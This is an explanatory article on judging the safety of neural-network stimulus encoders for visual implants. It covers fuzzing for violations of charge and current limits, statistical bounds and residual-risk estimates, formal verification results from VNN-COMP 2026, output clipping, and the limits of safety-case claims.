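With text, a judge's score can replace the violation proportion only if higher scores reliably mean greater harm. A score of 0.9 may mean only that the judge is more confident, so severity bands based on it could be misleading. Grouping near-copies and counting how many starting inputs led to a violation still make sense for text, but people should first confirm a sample from each group, because the largest group may consist of thousands of repeats of a single mistake by the judge.

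## What violations, and their absence, say about safety

A single violation of a numerical limit shows that the tested version of the model breaks that limit on a particular input, and anyone who has the model and the saved image can confirm it. This is enough to refute the claim that an encoder never exceeds its charge limit. A run that finds no violations proves much less, and its value depends on how the tester chose the images.

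A reported violation is least certain when the output is close to the limit, because computers round numbers differently. An output at 1.00001 times the limit on one machine may fall just below it on another. The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for software that verifies neural networks, rerun every reported violation with one fixed software version, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival that claims to have proved that the network stays within the limit. Someone testing an implant can rerun borderline cases on the device's own processor.

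The number of violations a fuzzer finds doesn't measure how often they would occur in use, because the fuzzer alters the images and keeps building on those that increase coverage. With a different coverage metric, it might find ten times as many violations on the same encoder, or a tenth as many.

### Comparing versions of an encoder

Counts are more useful for comparing models. Downing and colleagues ran VO-KMVP, the metric that bins violation proportions, on six versions of the retinal encoder and three of the cortical one, under identical conditions. Several retinal versions include a training penalty for long pulses or high frequencies, or a hard cap on frequency, meant to keep pulses within limits. Validation loss measures how far the predicted picture is from the intended one, so lower is better.

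| Retinal version | Validation loss | Violations found, compared with the larger-data version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0500 | Over 500,000 impossible pulses and charge violations combined |
| Larger training set | 0.0625 | (baseline) |
| Penalty on duration | 0.0703 | Fewer for charge, more for total current |
| Penalty on frequency | 0.0537 | Fewer overall |
| Both penalties | 0.0592 | Fewer impossible pulses, more for charge |
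| Frequency clipped | 0.0628 | Largest cut in impossible pulses |

The original encoder had the lowest loss of the six, so a developer who chose by loss alone would have picked it. But it produced 500,000 violations, so many that Downing and colleagues left it off their chart. If the count treats electrodes separately, as few as 1,112 images could account for that total, because each of the 225 electrodes can break both limits at once.

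The mixed results for the penalties probably come from trade-offs between settings. An electrode that fires for 1 ms at 400 µA delivers 0.4 µC. Delivering the same charge in 0.5 ms takes 800 µA, so ten such electrodes draw 8 mA instead of 4 mA, over the 6 mA limit. Similarly, an encoder that sends fewer pulses per second may need more charge in each one to make a spot look as bright. A developer who measured only impossible pulses would have counted the double penalty as a success and missed the extra charge violations.

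Safety and picture quality didn't trade off consistently. Among the five retinal versions on the chart, those with fewer total-current violations tended to have lower loss, while those with fewer charge violations tended to have higher loss. Five models are too few to establish either trend, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. But the penalty on frequency reduced both violations and loss, so making an encoder safer doesn't always make its pictures worse.

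Two versions of the cortical encoder broke the limit on active electrodes less often than the base version, but both still produced violations and had a higher loss. The version that learned to avoid activating neighbouring electrodes had a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.074 for the base version. The other, which was trained on the assumption that active electrodes amplify their neighbours, had a loss of 0.088. Downing and colleagues add that modelling such interactions tended to make unsafe amplitudes larger.

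### When a count ranks models fairly

Ranking models by violations is fair only if the search finds each model's faults about equally well. Every model needs the same limits, starting images, mutations and number of tests, but even then the search may work better on some models than on others.

Suppose small changes to an image move encoder A's outputs a lot and encoder B's only a little. Many mutated images fill new bins on A, so the fuzzer keeps them and builds up changes over many rounds. Few do on B, so the fuzzer mostly mutates the starting images again. B may then have fewer recorded violations only because the search stayed close to those images. Comparing the sizes of the two seed sets would reveal this.

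Conversely, A can have the higher count because many of its violations are near-copies caused by a single fault, even though B has more faults to repair. The tester should therefore group similar violations before comparing the totals.

Another way to compare two encoders, A and B, is to test each one on the images that made the other violate its limits. Suppose the fuzzer saves 1,000 such images for each encoder. If 900 of the images found on B also break A's limits, but only 300 of those found on A break B's, then B is probably safer. This comparison doesn't depend on how many violations each search found.

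A search can miss violations because it is poorly suited to the model. SoundnessBench, one set of problems in VNN-COMP, was designed to hide violations where a standard gradient search is unlikely to find them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry that uses such a search, found none in the 60 cases, so a ranking based on gradient search alone would have rated these networks as flawless. The competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found violations in 45 of the cases. Its developers also proposed this set of problems, but a rival tool found violations in 39.

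Real networks are rarely built to defeat a search, and SuperSimple did well elsewhere, finding 1,007 violations across the main track compared with 1,182 for the winner. Still, it's safest to rank models with at least two different searches, such as VO-KMVP and random images. A large gap that appears in both is good evidence that one model is safer on the limits tested, but a gap of a few per cent in one run is not.

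### What a clean set of test images shows

An empty result is easiest to interpret when the tester runs the model on independent images from a fixed source, without mutation. If a share p of the images from that source cause a violation, the chance that n of them all pass is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For a small p, the expression is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so:

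p ≈ 3/n

None of the retinal encoder's 10,000 ordinary test images produced an impossible pulse. If the images were independent, then by the rule of three the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

This bound applies only to images from the same source. Fuzzing found impossible pulses on the same encoder, but it used altered images and unfamiliar photographs, so the two results don't conflict. The rate for ordinary images may also be above zero. If one in 10,000 caused an impossible pulse, a run of 10,000 would still produce none 37% of the time.

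Even a rate of 0.03% could mean frequent violations. An implant that processes 20 images a second handles 72,000 an hour, and up to about 22 of them could produce an impossible pulse. To show that the rate is below one a day, assuming 16 hours of use, the tester would need about 3.5 million independent images with no violations. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one camera cover little more than eight minutes and mostly show the same scene, so they provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate photographs.

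The rule of three applies to a keep-none run that chooses among fixed starting images at random, but not to a guided fuzzing run, because each guided test depends on the results of earlier ones. If 50,000 keep-none tests find no violations, the violation rate is probably below 0.006% for images that those mutations make from those starting images. A patient is unlikely to see such images.

### How good was the search?

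A fuzzing run that finds no violations is more convincing if the tester knows that the same search can find this kind of fault. The tester can check this by running it on a model known to break the limit, such as the original retinal encoder. If the fuzzer finds an impossible pulse there within 200 tests but none in 50,000 tests of a new version, the new version is probably better. If it misses the known fault, its failure to find one in the new version isn't evidence that the new version is safer.

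Black-box searches can miss many violations. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entry that uses only a network's inputs and outputs, had 20 seconds for each case in a set of sentence-classification problems. The best tools and SuperSimple's gradient search each found violations in 662 cases, but SobolBox found them in only 203. On a set of networks with just two inputs, it found all 12 known violations. Finding no violations is generally stronger evidence of safety when the network has few inputs, because a search can cover more of the possibilities. But the number of inputs isn't the only factor, since SobolBox also found all 17 violations in networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components from at least 400 numbers.

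A flat coverage curve doesn't show that a search is finished. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports on 72-hour runs of fuzzers for ordinary software. Code coverage stayed largely flat after the first six hours, but measures based on bugs kept changing.

### Estimating the chance of a new discovery

Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) agrees but argues that testing can show how likely the next test is to find something new. He borrows the method from ecologists, who use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how much a survey has missed. For a fuzzer, a species is a kind of behaviour, such as a path through the program.

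The Good–Turing estimate is very simple. If n tests have shown f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once, then:

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ f₁/n

The reason is that a test chosen at random from the n tests, had it come last, would have been a discovery only if no other test showed the same behaviour. That is true of f₁ of the n tests.

Böhme applied this to AFL, the fuzzer for ordinary software, while it tested an image-processing library:

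| Time | Inputs tested | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 in 10 million |

AFL found no crashes. The residual risk is the chance that the next test will reveal a fault when none has appeared so far. Because a first crash would count as a new kind of behaviour, this risk can't be higher than the chance of finding something new, so the estimate of that chance is an upper limit on the residual risk.

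The same reasoning works for an encoder if the tester treats each bin as a species and counts how many tests land in it, including tests that the fuzzer discards. If VO-KMVP has a bin edge at 1 and no test has broken a limit, every bin from 1 upwards is empty, so the first violation must fill a new one. With VO-KMOC, which bins raw outputs, a violation can come from a new combination of duration and amplitude without filling any new bin, so the estimate is not an upper limit on the risk. The tester can fix this by counting "breaks the charge limit" as an extra species.

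The simple formula divides the number of bins seen only once by the number of tests, which causes a problem for an encoder because each image fills hundreds of bins. After one test of the retinal encoder, all 452 filled bins have appeared once, so the formula gives 452, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found the same problem in ordinary code, where one unusual run can reach a thousand new blocks. They instead count the tests that contain at least one behaviour seen only once, and divide that by the number of tests. If 50,000 tests leave 300 bins with a single visit, all from the same 40 images, the simple formula gives 0.6% and theirs gives 0.08%. On eight programs, their method's typical error was about a fifth of the simple formula's.

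### Why guided search distorts the estimate

Both formulas assume that every test comes from the same distribution. A guided fuzzer breaks this assumption each time it adds a seed. Suppose an image whose total current is 90% of the limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutating into a violation, while the starting images have almost no chance. Tests run before the fuzzer adds that image as a seed reveal almost nothing about the violation, and the chance that a test produces it rises sharply afterwards.

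Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz show in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimates designed for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the risk in guided runs. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer many times longer, even orders of magnitude longer, to bring the actual risk that low.

The AFL run shows a similar underestimate. Böhme estimated the number of paths still missing as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 24 hours, f₂ was 42 and the estimate was about 107 missing paths, but AFL found roughly 300 more over the next six days. AFL's guidance may explain part of the gap, although the formula can also give too low an estimate when many paths are extremely rare.

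In a guided search with many bins, counting bins separately makes the estimate too high and ignoring the guidance makes it too low, so the tester can't tell which way the result is wrong. A practical solution is to finish with an unguided phase. The tester freezes the seed set, chooses seeds from it uniformly at random and runs, say, 100,000 more tests without adding any to the set, so that all the tests come from one distribution. If none breaks a limit, the rule of three puts the violation rate for that phase below 0.003%. This rate applies to the fuzzer's tests and doesn't estimate how likely a patient is to encounter a violation.

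### Proving that a limit holds

Formal verification can prove that a limit holds for every input in a set, which no amount of sampling can do. One basic method calculates with ranges instead of single values. For example, if the neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 receives a first input between 0.7 and 0.9 and a second between 0.2 and 0.4, its weighted sum is between 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05 and 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. The activation function replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron's output is between 0 and 0.25 for every input in those ranges. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each of the network's outputs. If the top of the range for the current is below the limit, the limit is proved for every input in the set.

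Simple ranges ignore how neurons' outputs are related. If two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the two ranges puts it anywhere from −1 to 1. Over many layers, this can make the final range too wide to prove anything. Better tools track some of these relationships and split the input set into smaller pieces, which produces tighter ranges but takes more time. A tool may therefore return a proof, a violation or no answer.

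The networks in VNN-COMP 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The main track had 3,373 cases, each pairing a network with a property to check. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. It proved all 18 properties of the largest network, the image classifier VGG-16. These properties allowed changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 input values.

A network's operations, as well as its size, affect how hard it is to verify. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties for two small vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters but use more complicated operations. ACT, a tool from Zhang and Sui that includes their batch fuzzer, returned proofs for all 200. But the designers of that problem set had removed most cases with known violations, and they warn that the set may not expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs.

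Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid example. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and the winner had one. A developer who needs a proof for a medical device should therefore probably run two independently written tools.

Downing and colleagues tested their encoders but didn't try to verify them. The total-current limit would be easy to state because it is a sum of outputs. The charge limit is harder for some verification tools because it multiplies two outputs. In a VNN-COMP problem set on power grids, the designers had a similar difficulty and built the calculation into the network as extra layers.

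The input set is a bigger obstacle, because a proof might cover every image within eight brightness levels of one photograph, but the patient will see millions of other scenes. Another VNN-COMP problem set suggests a partial solution. It puts an image-generating network in front of a digit classifier, so the tool checks a continuous range of sheared digits instead of a box of pixel values. Six tools settled all 72 cases. An encoder's developer could do the same for tilted or dimmed scenes, but the proof would cover only images the generator can produce.

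Verification and fuzzing work well together. A violation that Zhang and Sui's fuzzer finds lies within the stated input bounds, so it disproves the property that a verifier would try to prove. Several VNN-COMP tools, including SuperSimple, search for a violation first and attempt a proof only if they find none.

### Clipping the output

A developer can also guarantee a limit without proving anything about the network, by correcting its output. For charge, one line of code is enough:

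```
amplitude = min(amplitude, charge_limit / duration)
```

With a retinal limit of 628 nC and a pulse of 0.45 ms, this safeguard reduces 1,500 µA to about 1,396 µA. The charge can't exceed the limit whatever the encoder produces, which is a stronger guarantee than fuzzing can offer. Checking one line of code is also much easier than verifying a network. An implant without such a safeguard would be hard to justify.

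The main objection to relying on clipping alone is that it hides a faulty encoder from its developer, as Downing and colleagues point out. The encoder may then end up on another device with a different safeguard or none.

Clipping can also distort the image the patient sees. Suppose three electrodes should receive 1,200, 800 and 400 µA, and the safeguard caps each at 800 µA. The two brightest spots then look the same. Scaling all the currents down together keeps their proportions but may make faint spots disappear. If a patient needs 274 µA to see anything, a spot produced by 300 µA disappears when the safeguard scales the current to 240 µA. To meet the limit on active electrodes, the safeguard has to switch some off.

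How much this matters depends on how often the safeguard acts. Clipping the frequency in the retinal version barely changed the average validation loss, which was 0.0628 with clipping and 0.0625 without, although the average could hide serious damage to a few images. A safeguard that records each intervention would show how often the encoder exceeds its limits in real use, which fuzzing can't measure. The developer could also save the images that triggered the safeguard as starting points for the next search.

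### Reading the range before searching

A built-in cap prevents violations of a safety limit only if it is no higher than that limit. The cortical encoder's design caps the charge of each pulse at 21.76 nC, but the safety limit is 20.4 nC. Comparing the two numbers reveals the fault without running any images through the encoder.

Running images through the encoder still shows how often it reaches the unsafe range. For one simulated patient, Downing and colleagues sorted the base version's violations by severity. Severe violations were less common than mild ones for total current and active electrodes, but charge violations tended to be at the highest level the cap allows. Lowering the cap to 20.4 nC would eliminate all the charge violations and weaken the strongest pulses by about 6%. The developer should then check the pictures again, because the encoder learned to use the old range.

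Checking the output range can also show that an encoder cannot violate a limit. The cortical encoder's pulses always fit within their period, so there is no reason to search for ones that don't. In other cases, the range leaves the question open. Nothing in the retinal design described by Downing and colleagues stops it from activating too many electrodes, although their fuzzer never found an image that made it do so. A search is most useful in these open cases.

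### What a safety case can claim

Developers of high-risk systems often write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A fuzzing campaign can support some of its claims but not others:

| Claim | Does fuzzing support it? |
|---|---|
| The encoder can break this limit | Yes. One reproducible violation is enough. |
| Version B is safer than version A on these limits | Partly. Different searches should agree, with equal budgets and repeated runs. |
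| The safeguard stops the unsafe outputs found so far | Yes, if the tester replays every one through it. |
| Retraining removed the faults found so far | Only for the saved images. A new search should use different starting images. |
| A search of this kind and length finds no violations | Yes, if the report gives the settings and shows that the search can find known faults. |
| The encoder never breaks the limit | No. This needs a proof or a safeguard that enforces the limit. |
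| Violations occur less than once a day in use | No. This needs representative images or records from real use. |
| Outputs within the limits can't harm the patient | No. This depends on whether the limits are right and complete. |

Finding no violations becomes weaker evidence of safety each time a developer retrains the encoder on its failures and repeats the same search, because the encoder may improve only on the kinds of images that the fuzzer makes. The developer can avoid this by reserving one set of starting images and one search method for a final test, and not retraining on the results.

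*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certifiers could set a maximum residual risk and issue certificates that state the conditions under which they hold. Its risk estimate applies to attackers who have no more resources than the assessor and no better fuzzer. For an implant, the conditions would include the exact version of the encoder, the limits, the starting images, the mutations and the number of tests. A result such as "no violations in 50,000 tests" is almost impossible to interpret without these details.

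The largest gap in the evidence on stimulus encoders is between simulation and the implanted device. Downing and colleagues recommend that later tests include real hardware to account for electrode impedance (how strongly the electrode and tissue resist the current) and how efficiently charge passes into the tissue.

Small differences in hardware can push a safe output over a limit. Suppose the device can set current only in steps of 10 µA. The clipping code above allows 1,395 µA for 0.45 ms, which would deliver 627.75 nC. If the device rounds the current up to 1,400 µA, the electrode delivers 630 nC, which is over the limit. A fuzzer that reads only the encoder's output would miss this. The tester would need to replay both the violations and the safe outputs closest to the limits, and measure the current at the electrodes.
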